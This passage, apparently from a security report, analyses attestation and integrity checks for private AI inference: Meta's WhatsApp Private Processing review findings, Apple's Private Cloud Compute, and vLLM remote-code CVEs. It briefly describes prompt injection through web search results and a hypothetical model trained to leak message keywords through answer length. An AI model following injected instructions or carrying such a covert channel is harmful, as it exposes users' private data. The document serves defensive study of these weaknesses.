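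Trail of Bits concludes from both findings that a TEE must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Validation is reasonable for short settings with a narrow format, but it would be a poor choice for the hardware tables, because deciding whether an arbitrary program is harmless is far harder than checking that a value contains only letters and digits.

### Checks that did not do their job

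Some other findings concerned checks that Meta had built but that did not protect the user. When a CVM loaded a model or a set of prompts, a verification service compared their hashes with the log. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the verification service correctly reported an error and failed, but the main service started anyway, and a user could not have noticed. The start-up configuration ran the verification first but did not require it to succeed before starting the main service. After Meta's fix, a failed verification stops the main service from starting.

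The GPU had a similar weakness. The CVM switched the GPU into confidential mode but never requested its attestation, so a device posing as a confidential GPU could have received users' data. The CVM now verifies the GPU before starting the main service.

The client's check of the attestation also had two faults. The signed report contained no value chosen by the client, so anyone who stole a CVM's connection key once could have reused it with the old report indefinitely. The client also accepted the patch level reported by the processor's firmware, although compromised firmware could report a false one. Meta added a client-chosen value, or nonce, to the report and made the client compare the patch level with AMD's certificate.

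Trail of Bits thinks negative testing would have caught many of these issues. In a negative test, engineers deliberately supply a bad file or break a component and check that the system refuses to continue. An ordinary test with valid models would have passed even if the verification service could not stop the machine.

### From the launch digest to the containers

Meta's current design divides the software in a CVM into layers, and each layer checks what loads after it.

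| Component | What checks it | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, kernel command line and initial file system | AMD's security processor measures them, and the connecting client checks the result | Signed log entry for the CVM image |
| Root file system | Code in the initial file system | Hash stored in the initial file system |
| GPU firmware and driver | The CVM | NVIDIA's reference values |
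| Application containers | Package loader and attestation agent | Manifest and signed log entries |
| Models and prompts | Verification service in the CVM | Signed log entries |

The initial file system is a small set of files that the kernel uses to start up. It contains the hash of the root file system, which holds the rest of the base software, so the launch digest covers the root file system indirectly. If somebody changes a program there, the root file system's hash no longer matches the stored one, and changing the stored hash alters the launch digest. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, the CVM also protects the root file system with dm-verity, so a host that controls the disk cannot swap in other contents later, as Bohling and colleagues did in their attack on IMA.

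The applications that handle messages come in containers, not in the root file system. A container is a package that holds a program with the files it needs and runs apart from the rest of the system. Hess and colleagues reviewed Meta's plan for this arrangement, which lets separate teams maintain the base image and the applications. Updating an application doesn't require a new base image, so outside researchers don't have to analyse the base again after every update.

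The package loader, a program in the root file system, verifies and starts the containers. Before start-up, the host places each package in a shared folder with its manifest and its log proof. A manifest lists package names, versions and expected hashes. The loader copies the package into the CVM, hashes it, compares the hash with the manifest and the proof, and only then starts the container. Copying first prevents the host from changing the package between the check and its use.

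The white paper describes the manifest both as part of the root file system and as a file that the host supplies. The launch digest fixes a manifest in the root file system, but a dishonest host could rewrite a manifest it supplies to match a malicious package. In that case, the system would rely on the log proof to keep the package out. Meta also allows different versions of a container to run on the same base image, so a client cannot determine from the launch digest alone which version it is using.

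The loader starts each container only once, at boot, and loading another version requires restarting the CVM. Meta chose this restriction to avoid a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It closes the gap for ordinary updates, because the loader cannot replace a container that has passed the check while the CVM is running. However, a flaw in the application could still let an attacker change the running program in memory.

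### The attestation bundle and who vouches for it

The attestation agent, another program in the root file system, tells clients what the CVM has loaded. For each new connection it does the following:

1. It generates a new pair of encryption keys.
2. It assembles a bundle with the client's nonce, the processor's certificates, and log proofs for the CVM image and every additional component.
3. It hashes the public key and the bundle, and passes the hashes to AMD's security processor.
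4. The security processor signs a report that contains these hashes and the launch digest.
5. The agent puts the report, the bundle and the public key into a certificate and sends it to the client.

AMD's signature ties the bundle to this CVM and this connection, so the host cannot remove a proof or substitute one from another machine. But the hardware measures only the launch state and signs whatever bundle hash the agent supplies, so the client has to trust the agent to list the containers, models and prompts correctly. This trust is reasonable as long as the agent has not been compromised, because the launch digest covers its code.

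Container attestation fails if an attacker takes over the CVM from inside. Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious container that escaped its isolation could report false container measurements to hide the breach. They called this a significant change from the existing design, which included the applications in the measured image. A TPM would preserve the IMA log entries made before a compromise, but Meta's agent builds a new list of container measurements for every connection, so an attacker who controls the agent can replace the whole list.

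Meta reduces the risk by isolating the containers with Linux's security features and limiting their routes out of the CVM. It also followed the reviewers' advice to refuse any package without a valid log proof, so an attacker who starts with a malicious container has to leave a public log entry. The proof requirement doesn't protect against a flaw in a container that isn't malicious. Hess and colleagues assessed the plan but not its implementation, while NCC Group's later work covered the container isolation.

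### One model file, from release to acceptance

The log replaces a fixed list of expected hashes. When Meta archives a model's weights, it sends their digest to Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that keeps the log. The digest goes into a namespace, a labelled part of the log for one kind of component, in this case the predictor's language models. Cloudflare adds a timestamp and a sequence number, which Meta calls an epoch, and signs the entry. Meta stores this signed entry, the transparency proof, with the model.

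When a predictor starts, its host supplies the model and the model's proof. Before loading the model, the CVM hashes it and checks the proof, and the attestation agent adds the proof to its bundle. The orchestrator then connects to the predictor and checks the bundle against a policy, which lists the components that must have a proof and the namespace each proof must come from. The orchestrator refuses the connection if the model's proof is missing, comes from the wrong namespace, has expired or is on the revocation list.

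The phone accepts the model indirectly. It verifies that the orchestrator runs logged software, and that software verifies the predictor. The phone also sends the orchestrator a timestamp, minimum patch levels for AMD's firmware and the log keys it trusts. The orchestrator combines them with its own policy and applies the stricter requirement. Users can inspect the evidence by turning on transparency reports in the app, which cover every TEE that processed their data.

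WhatsApp clients used to accept a valid signature from any namespace, including test logs that nobody monitored. An insider could have registered a malicious image in a test log and used it for real traffic. Meta's first fix restricted clients to a set of trusted namespaces, but Hess and colleagues noted that one trusted type of machine could still impersonate another. The current policies name the namespace expected for each service, which addresses that concern.

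### Expiry and revocation

Meta may discover a flaw in a model that it considered acceptable a year earlier. Both reviews found that clients did not check the age of a log proof, so an insider could have kept using an old CVM image with known vulnerabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper warned of the same weakness when a key server keeps retired programs on its list.

Each proof now expires after a period that depends on the component. Meta releases a new CVM base image every week, and proofs for each image last for weeks, with a limit of three weeks at the time of the fix review. Models change less often, and their proofs last for months.

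To withdraw a component sooner, Meta adds it to a revocation list that covers all the components. Meta publishes a new list every three hours. Cloudflare signs each list, and the signature expires after 24 hours. The attestation bundle includes the list, and the client checks that none of the machine's components is on it.

The 24-hour limit still lets a dishonest host keep a revoked model in use for up to a day. Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at 09:00, Meta revokes a model at 10:00, and the next list appears at 12:00. An honest host delivers the new list, and clients soon reject the model. A dishonest host can keep supplying the 09:00 list, which clients accept until 09:00 the next day, so the revoked model can stay in use for 23 hours. That is far better than the months the model's own proof would allow. But revocation depends on Meta deciding to withdraw the model, so it does not protect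 users from a model that Meta approves of and they would not.

All these time limits need a clock that the host cannot turn back. The CVM gets an authenticated time from the network when it boots, then counts forward with a processor timer that the hypervisor cannot influence. The phone's timestamp provides an independent check, and the orchestrator uses the later of the two times.

### Models and prompts that researchers cannot open

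Meta gives eligible researchers access to the binaries, the revocation lists and the identities of the authorised processors. It keeps models and system prompts private. A researcher can confirm from the log when Meta registered a new model, but cannot examine the weights. In 2025, Hess and colleagues described an arrangement in which outside companies could review private components under confidentiality agreements.

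Meta justifies the division by saying that private components contain no code. That was unsafe to assume at the time of the review, because the CVMs loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can run code as it loads. An insider could have hidden code in a file that only contracted reviewers could open. Hess and colleagues rated the issue informational, and Meta resolved it by moving to the model server vLLM. The white paper says that vLLM now loads weights in the safetensors format, which holds only data.

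Model weights can affect privacy even when they contain no code. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give much longer answers when a message contains certain keywords. Encryption hides an answer's words but not its length, so somebody watching the network could tell which requests contained a keyword. Meta agreed that the impact was low and did not fix the problem. It argued that the attack would require sophisticated work and reveal little about users whom the attacker could not identify. Such a model could still have a valid digest, a current proof and a place in the correct namespace, so passing these attestation checks does not rule out the leak.

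The digest of a private component also omitted the names of its files. Meta hashed the contents of each file, sorted the results by file name, and hashed them together. Two folders with the same contents in the same order therefore had the same digest, even if their file names differed. Programs find files by name, so the digest did not establish which contents a program would use for which purpose. Hess and colleagues recommended packing each folder, including its file names, into one archive and hashing that.

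Meta did not resolve this issue, which the reviewers rated low. It replied that private components could not run code and that code review and access controls limited the attack. This reply is persuasive about code, especially since the format changed, but less so about behaviour, because a renamed prompt could change what the model does with a conversation without running any code.

Meta may delay releasing the components it opens to researchers, typically by up to 90 days, when they contain a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced. By the fix review, Meta had put its binaries under version control and published more of the source, but Hess and colleagues still considered the images not fully reproducible from source. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require open source code and reproducible builds for every component.

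### A log whose entries are not linked

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one root hash. Changing an old entry changes the root, so two researchers can compare root hashes to tell whether they have seen the same history. A short proof can also show that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

Meta's log has no such tree. A footnote in the white paper describes it as a simple log that a third party maintains. Cloudflare signs each epoch separately, so it could give one researcher a digest for an epoch and later give another researcher a different one, both with valid signatures. The researchers would have to compare their records epoch by epoch to detect the change.

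Hess and colleagues suggested a small remedy that works like the extension rule for hardware registers:

new log digest = H(old log digest, new entry)

With this rule, two researchers who agree on the latest digest must also agree on every earlier entry. The reviewers also suggested moving to a Merkle tree in the longer term because it allows shorter proofs. Meta answered that an attack would already require two separate companies to cooperate, and that later versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically. The October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

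The current design therefore relies on Cloudflare not colluding with Meta, just as the anonymous routing relies on Fastly not doing so. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that both companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. In the reviewers' view, users are ultimately protected by the harm that the companies' reputations would suffer if collusion were discovered. This is a real deterrent, but a client cannot verify it the way it can verify a signature.

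### The host channel that stays open

A CVM receives files from its host through two channels. The first carries files that stay the same for the life of the CVM, such as the proofs for its image. It operates only during boot and closes before the first client request. The second stays open as long as the CVM runs, because some files need refreshing. The main example is the revocation list. Without new lists, the CVM would have no valid one after 24 hours, and clients would refuse to connect.

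Meta deliberately created the open channel as a secondary load path. It ends at a program called TEE Secure Analysis, which validates each file before copying it into the CVM. The program also lets operators request a small set of diagnostic data at a limited rate. The program's code is part of the measured image, so researchers can examine which files and requests it accepts.

As with the environment variables, the client relies on the code that filters the input. A revocation list is signed and has an expiry date, so it is much safer to accept than an unsigned settings file. The remaining danger is a bug in the code that reads the files. Meta acknowledges that any interface with the hypervisor could let a host influence the CVM, including by changing a file while the CVM is loading it. It therefore limits the number of inputs and monitors the hosts.

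### Web search

A model's training data doesn't include today's news or the latest sports scores, so questions about them require a search. In Private Processing, the model writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The CVM sends this query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. The results return to the CVM, and the model uses them in its answer.

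At this point the service no longer hides everything from Meta. An attestation can establish which program sent the query, but that program is designed to send part of the user's request outside the protected machine. Which part it sends depends on the model and its prompts, and researchers cannot inspect either.

Meta limits each outgoing query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so at most 500 characters can leave per prompt. Meta does not associate the queries with the user's identity. It also says it built the model and prompts to put as little information as possible in the queries, although a short query can still contain a name or a medical condition.

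Web search results are another unmeasured input. They are text from the open web, where a page can contain instructions that a model follows as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. Web search also sends data to Meta and a search company. This does not fit the statement in Meta's threat model that prompt injection exposes nothing to outside parties because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. In the white paper's section on search, however, Meta gives prompt injection as a reason for the limit of five queries.

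Users can turn web search off in the app's settings. If they leave it on, they can see the exact queries and the sources alongside each answer, but only after the queries have left the CVM.

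## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: no software added at run time

Meta's machines load containers and models after boot and attest each one to the client. Apple's rules are stricter for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. One of the five core requirements in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) is that Apple's administrators must have no privileged access to a running server, or node. PCC must also have no way to expand privileged access at run time, "such as by loading additional software".

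Apple's reason is the risk posed by remote shells, which let someone type commands into a distant machine. Operators of ordinary cloud services usually keep one for emergencies, but it is hard to limit what people do while using it. An engineer backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data, and criminals try to steal the credentials for the shell.

Read literally, the requirement restricts access, and loading software is only an example. Apple enforces a broader rule for code by preventing a running node from accepting any new programs. Models and settings are a separate matter because they can change a node's behaviour without adding a program.

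### How a node refuses new code

The original PCC nodes use Apple's own processors and an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS. Secure Boot allows only authorised software to load at start-up. After that, a program can run only if it is in the node's trust cache, a list of permitted code that Apple signs and approves for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, loads the list so that nobody can change it while the node runs. If an insider copied an unlisted program onto the disk, the node would not run it.

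This is the fixed-list loader from the first section, built into the operating system. The unchangeable list also prevents just-in-time compilation, which can produce code that IMA misses. An attacker who finds a bug in a permitted program could still misuse the instructions already there. Apple uses other defences to make that harder, including sandboxing and writing the parts that control inference in Swift, a memory-safe language.

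A list of permitted programs does not control what a permitted interpreter reads, as the Python case showed. PCC should be less exposed to this than a typical AI server, because Swift is a compiled language and Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools out of the node. Nobody can switch on the developer mode found on Apple's other devices, and logs and metrics can leave the node only if Apple has specified and audited them in advance.

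### Separate packages and the public log

Apple can package software separately from the operating system in signed disk images called cryptexes. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) traced how a Mac handles them at start-up. The Mac attached 23 cryptexes, mostly for Apple Intelligence, one after another. It validated each image and its manifest before attaching the image to the file system.

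PCC uses cryptexes, as Macs do. The 2026 contents list of Apple's PCC security guide, archived by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on the cryptexes that distribute the cloud applications. Packaging software separately is compatible with the ban on adding software at run time as long as the attestation covers what is in the packages. According to Apple, the code-signing system that blocks unauthorised software also ensures that the attestation includes all code on the node.

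Apple publishes the measurements of each production release in an append-only transparency log. It promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. Nobody can remove a logged release without detection, and researchers can check the log's consistency, which they cannot do with Meta's log because its entries are not linked.

The user's device encrypts each request, then encrypts the request's key only to nodes whose attested measurements match a logged release, so a node running anything else cannot read the request. The device also limits each request to a small group of nodes. A load balancer proposes the group without knowing who the user is. This makes it hard to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised node, which limits what a physical attack on one node can achieve.

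### Models, adapters and settings

Apple gives models the same integrity protection as code. It uses the technology behind the Signed System Volume, a macOS feature that checks system files against a signed tree of hashes, much as dm-verity does on Linux. If a node checks model files each time it reads them, as macOS does with system files, the switched-disk attack used against IMA would fail there.

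Integrity protection ensures that a node uses a model Apple approved, but it doesn't show the client which one. Apple promises to publish measurements of "all code running on PCC" and to release the operating system, applications and other executables. Neither promise mentions model weights, so the 2024 design leaves unclear whether a device can identify the model from the attestation.

Adapters make the same problem worse, because the choice of adapter can change with each request. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones that contacts PCC. They found that a request passed to this software names a model, an adapter and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model. However, Apple could change the weights behind a name without changing the name. The request also does not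 show whether the node had the adapter at boot or fetched it later.

The researchers repeated some requests to check whether the model had changed during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. The answers stayed the same, even though Apple and Google had announced a new model in January. This is reasonable evidence that Apple had not replaced the model, but weaker than comparing hashes, because a slightly altered model could give the same answers to a small sample of requests.

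Some configuration can change while a node runs. The guide's 2026 contents list, as ConductAtlas captured it, describes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a node's behaviour between boots, and an appendix covers the services that read these settings. PCC therefore has at least one secondary load path, for data. These short descriptions are not enough to show an attestation gap because they leave out which settings can change, who must approve them and whether the node measures them.

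Such details matter, as WhatsApp's environment variables showed. A PCC node should refuse any library outside its trust cache, but a setting might turn off a check or send a request to a different model without adding any code. Apple's reward programme for security researchers allows for this kind of fault. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it pays up to $50,000 for a data leak caused by a deployment or configuration problem, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

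### Agents and Google's servers in 2026

Apfelpage's *KI-Server für Apple Intelligence* reported that in early 2026 a published PCC release contained references to an "Agent Worker" and to servers with Apple's M5 chip, so outsiders could learn about both from the software. The guide's later contents list describes a PCC Agent that carries out workflows by calling tools on other PCC nodes. Nodes check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device, much as WhatsApp's orchestrator checks the predictor.

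Another agent holds conversations over a persistent connection and keeps "bounded cross-request state". In 2024 Apple promised that a node would delete a user's data after returning the response. A conversational agent has to keep some data between responses, so the privacy of this feature depends on what the node keeps and for how long.

The larger change came on 8 June 2026, when Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini family and runs the most demanding tasks on Google Cloud. The Google Cloud nodes use Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell. Apple still approves all PCC software, and its devices trust only the software it has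 approved.

Apple's ban on privileged interfaces that could let its staff bypass the privacy guarantees still stood after the expansion. Apple says that its core requirements, including the one on privileged access, "remain exactly the same", and an August capture quoted in ConductAtlas' *apple private cloud compute security guide* retains the ban.

It is less clear how Apple enforces the ban on adding software at run time on the new hardware. The Secure Enclave and its unchangeable trust cache are part of Apple's processors. With TDX, software in the guest has to block new code. Apple lists several protections for the Google nodes, such as frequent replacement of the inference processes and a separate CVM for the attested keys, but the June announcement does not explain what stops a running node from accepting new code. Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the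 summer and update its security guide later in the year.

Most CVM systems leave the host's software out of the attestation, but Apple's new design includes the host's firmware and operating system in the software subject to its transparency and access rules. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

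This makes a single dishonest or careless vendor less dangerous, but users must also rely on more vendors. Husain and Nguyen (2026) point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that the expansion adds firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that users must trust. Two roots of trust help only if each can expose a fault in the other, and Apple's short account does not describe how the nodes combine them.

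### What the closed design costs

Apple's ban on adding software at run time makes code much easier to verify. If a node attests to a logged release, a researcher can find every program the node may run in that release. Meta's clients instead have to trust an agent's list of containers, and a verifier using IMA has to assess a growing log.

Private Cloud Compute is slower to change because a node cannot add code to its trust cache while it runs. A new feature or security fix needs a new approved release and, in practice, a restart. Engineers who need an unusual measurement to diagnose a fault cannot install a tool for it immediately. These delays seem worth accepting for a service that processes private messages, particularly since Apple can move requests to other nodes while it updates one.

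The lack of an open plugin system is a more serious restriction. When Dittmar and colleagues studied PCC, outside developers had no public interface for sending it their own requests, let alone for adding code. To build a simple chat program, the researchers had to switch off two of macOS's security protections on a test machine. Apple can impose these limits because it controls both the node's software and the devices that connect to it. A hosting company whose customers bring their own models and adapters would have to review and sign each one, or give up the ban on adding software at run time.

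The ban could also lead engineers to control more of a node's behaviour through settings, if changing a setting doesn't require the full release that changing a program does. A researcher assessing PCC would therefore need to examine the possible effects of its run-time configuration as closely as its code.

### What outsiders can test

In October 2024 Apple released the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. The ordinary programs are identical to those on a node, but Apple adapted the kernel and boot process and supplied a virtual Secure Enclave. Researchers can modify and debug the software, which nobody can do on a production node.

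| What a researcher wants to know | What the researcher can do | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which software Apple released | Check the log and download the binaries | Nobody can rebuild the binaries from public source |
| How a release handles a request | Boot it on a Mac and inspect it | The kernel and boot process differ from production |
| How the production model behaves | Send it requests from an Apple device | The research environment has only demonstration models |
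| How production nodes apply their checks | Send altered requests and observe the response | Researchers cannot run their own programs on those nodes |

Apple has published source code for some components, including the ones that create and check attestations. Researchers have to analyse the rest as compiled programs. Dittmar and colleagues note that these programs lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that would make them easier to follow.

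When testing the live service, the researchers found one difference from the published source. Each PCC request carries a token showing that the device is eligible. In the published code, the node verifies the token's signature, but the live node still processed a request when the researchers replaced the signature with zeros. It did reject tokens with certain other fields erased. The signature check appeared to be present but inactive. A configuration setting or a difference between the source and the compiled program could explain this, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

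This fault did not expose anyone's messages, and a request still needed a second valid token. But it shows that reading the source code is not enough to learn which checks a node performs. Apple acknowledged the researchers' reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

Husain and Nguyen examined what could go wrong with Apple Reference Image even if every check worked. In this service, PCC turns raw data from an iPhone's camera into an authenticated photograph. They built a small imitation of the process with two server programs and put both programs' measurements in a simulated transparency log. One program only processed photographs, while the other also kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that training on the photograph would make to a model's weights.

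The simulated client accepted both programs, and they returned identical files for 27 photographs. But the second program had also saved a gradient that was enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of its input almost perfectly. If a unit in a model's first layer computes w·x + b from an input x, the gradient for its weights w is x multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for b is that number, so dividing the first by the second recovers x. The saved gradient was in effect a scaled copy of the small image, and it took up about 48 KB, the same as that image stored as four-byte colour values.

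The client's acceptance was expected, because the researchers had approved both programs. The experiment does not show that Apple keeps or trains on photographs, and the imitation lacked some of PCC's defences. A real node discards its storage keys at every restart and limits what data can leave through its logs. Researchers can also inspect the published binaries for code that computes gradients. The user's device does not inspect them, so its protection against an approved program that keeps data depends on somebody finding the code and Apple withdrawing the release.

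## vLLM's remote-code setting and three load paths that ignored it

Apple can ban new code on its nodes because it approves every model they run. Most operators download models published by others, and some of these contain programs. vLLM, the open-source model server that Meta adopted for Private Processing, has a setting, trust_remote_code, that should stop such programs from running without the operator's permission. Between December 2025 and March 2026, three security advisories described load paths on which vLLM ran them without that permission.

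### Why a model download can contain programs

When a server does not support a model's architecture, the model's developers can supply the missing Python code in its repository. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The number of new repositories with custom code peaked in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new model families. An operator who wants the latest models therefore has a higher than 1.74% chance of needing such code.

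The auto_map entry in a model's configuration file pairs a standard role, such as the model's configuration class, with a Python class in a particular file. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which vLLM uses, can fetch that file and import it, which runs the code. The entry can point to a different repository, so an operator who has inspected every file in the model's own repository may not have seen the code that will run.

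The weights file can contain a program too if it is a pickle file, the format Meta used before it moved to safetensors. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine. Most of the instructions rebuild ordinary objects, such as lists and arrays, but some can import a function and call it.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Developers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model to safetensors, and *PickleBall* (2025) counted 1.70 billion monthly downloads of repositories that contain both. This figure overstates the number of pickle files that people open because, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers loads the safetensors version when there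 is one.

Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious content, but a clean result is little evidence that a model's Python code is safe. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of the scanners it uses on repositories with custom code. The scanners reported nothing in the Python files that can run during loading, because they mainly examine stored model files such as pickles.

### What the setting promises

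vLLM should refuse to run Python code from a model repository when trust_remote_code is off, which is the default. When the setting is on, vLLM can run that code without checking or isolating it. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues studied, some developers thought the setting only allowed a model's metadata to load, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model.

The setting matters most to an operator who wants to try an unfamiliar model without reading its code. With the setting off, the operator expects vLLM to treat the download as data, but the three flaws meant that code in the download could still run.

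### The three advisories

Each publicly disclosed vulnerability has a CVE number, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10.

| Vulnerability | Load path | Missing check | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Configuration class for a Nemotron vision-language model | The class did not consult the setting | All before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | Model registry at start-up | The registry did not consult the setting | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 | 8.8 |
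| CVE-2026-27893 | Sub-components of Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 | Two model files always gave permission | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 | 8.8 |

A vision-language model has a component for images, with its own configuration nested inside the main one. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, vLLM's class for the Nemotron model read the auto_map entry in that nested configuration, then fetched and ran the Python class named there, regardless of the operator's remote-code setting. The code could come from a second repository, while the model's own repository looked harmless. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) dates the advisory to 2 December 2025.

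The January flaw was broader because it did not depend on one type of model. vLLM's model registry matches a model's architecture to the code that implements it. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that the registry went through the auto_map entries and tried to import each class without checking the setting, whether the model came from Hugging Face or a local folder. The code ran before the server handled any request. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) notes that an attacker needed no access to the server's interface, so passwords on that interface would not have helped. Operators who had installed the December fix by upgrading to 0.11.1 were still exposed until 0.14.0.

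In the third case, vLLM did use loading functions that check for permission, but it always granted that permission for two components. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reports that two model files called Hugging Face's functions with trust_remote_code fixed at "True", overriding the operator's "False". The calls loaded Nemotron VL's vision model and Kimi K2.5's image processor. Both earlier fixes were present, but they applied to different code paths. The advisory recommends passing on the operator's setting and showing a clear error if a component needs code that the operator has not allowed.

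The same two files later received a second CVE number. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) gives the publication date as 28 May and describes the flaw as an incomplete fix for the first two. That description is fair if the earlier fixes were meant to enforce the setting throughout vLLM, although each did repair the load path it addressed.

### Similar faults in related software

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had its remote-code check inside the function that downloads a model, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026). Loading a model from a local folder skipped that function and therefore the check. If the code came from a second repository, the check looked at the first repository's files. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that loads every custom module.

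Another Diffusers flaw was a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The library made one request to Hugging Face to check a model's configuration and another to download the files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran measured about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. If the repository changed during that time, Diffusers could run code added after the check.

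In other cases, the software overrode the user's setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a path in Transformers 5.2.0 that read trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration file and used that value instead of the user's "False". An untrusted model's author could therefore grant the permission the user had refused.

SGLang, another model server, could also override the setting. When it loaded a tokenizer with trust_remote_code off, Transformers sometimes returned only a generic one. SGLang then silently tried again with the setting on, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-7669*. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7669* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and difficult to exploit. Such a retry can make more models work, which may be why an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

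### One central gate instead of scattered checks

If every part of a program that loads code has to enforce the setting, one omission can defeat it. Suppose a server has 20 such parts and its developers handle each correctly with a probability of 98%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are correct is 0.98^20, or about 67%. These figures are illustrative, but adding support for new models also adds places where a developer can forget the check.

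A central gate puts the check in the function that performs the import, as Diffusers now does. This gate would have stopped the first two vLLM flaws, because the configuration class and the registry both used the same Transformers function to load code. It might not have stopped the third, because a model file can still pass "True" if the gate accepts a permission value from its caller. The gate therefore needs to read the operator's choice from one protected place and ignore any other value. A new model file that omits the setting will then fail to load its custom code, which is inconvenient but safe.

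The permission check should also come before the download. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, describes a function that saved a repository's Python file in a cache before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, Transformers did not run the file but left it on the disk, where a later load might use it. The flaw affected versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, and no patch was available when CERT/CC published the note on 1 September.

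### Pinned revisions, safer formats and a closed network

An operator can also fix which versions of a model's files vLLM loads. Hugging Face stores models in a version-control system, and Transformers uses the "main" branch unless the user chooses another revision. A branch can change at any time, but a commit identifier always refers to the same version. vLLM accepts separate revisions for the model, its code and its tokenizer. Pinning all three to reviewed commits protects the operator if somebody later takes over the publisher's account.

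Pinning doesn't make a malicious commit safe, and it may not cover every file. The faulty call in CVE-2025-66448 did not specify a revision, so vLLM would have fetched the second repository's current code even if the operator had pinned the first. Model code can also download more files. Siddiq and colleagues' analysis flagged 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face in code that can run while its models load.

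Weight-only formats such as safetensors remove the danger of pickle, but they would not have prevented any of the three vLLM flaws, which involved separate Python files. The operator also has to require the safe format, not just prefer it, because vLLM's automatic option falls back to PyTorch's older format if a model has no safetensors file. CERT/CC reported under CVE-2026-15976 that a similar fallback in SGLang allowed unrestricted pickle loading when an operator updated a model's weights.

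Some operators still need pickle because a model is available in no other format. A restricted loader allows only approved functions, but Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall's loader could not load 51 of 252 harmless models. Scanning models before loading them avoids these loading failures but produces false alarms. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

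Even a format without executable weights can contain text that a server treats as a program. GGUF files can include a chat template, which formats a conversation for the model. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang, CVE-2026-5760, that could let a malicious template run Python code on the server.

Blocking network access during loading prevents a server from fetching code that the operator did not supply, so it would have stopped the second-repository attack in CVE-2025-66448. It also makes it harder for malicious code to send data out while the block is in place. But it would not have stopped vLLM from running code already in a local model folder, which the registry flaw allowed. The operator also has to download everything the model needs, including its tokenizer, before loading.

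Of these measures, a central gate best enforces the operator's choice because it works wherever the code comes from. A closed network is the best second measure because it still helps if the gate has a flaw. Pinning and safe formats matter most once the operator has decided which files to allow.

### What attestation of the server image would show

Suppose an operator builds a CVM image that contains vLLM 0.13.0 and a start-up file that turns trust_remote_code off. The launch digest covers both. After the machine starts, it downloads a model with a malicious Python class, and vLLM imports the class because of the registry flaw.

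If a client then asks for a quote, the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the launch digest matches the published value. The image hash is unchanged because the downloaded code was never part of the image. The client can also confirm from the digest that the operator switched remote code off. But the malicious code is running inside the CVM, where it may be able to read customers' prompts. A run-time register would reveal the code only if something in the guest had measured the Python file, and IMA often does not measure imported modules.

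Attestation becomes more useful once the flaw is public. A verifier who knows that the digest belongs to an image with vLLM 0.13.0 can remove that digest from the list of accepted values, and clients will then reject the machine until the operator upgrades. The digest cannot show whether anyone had already exploited the flaw.

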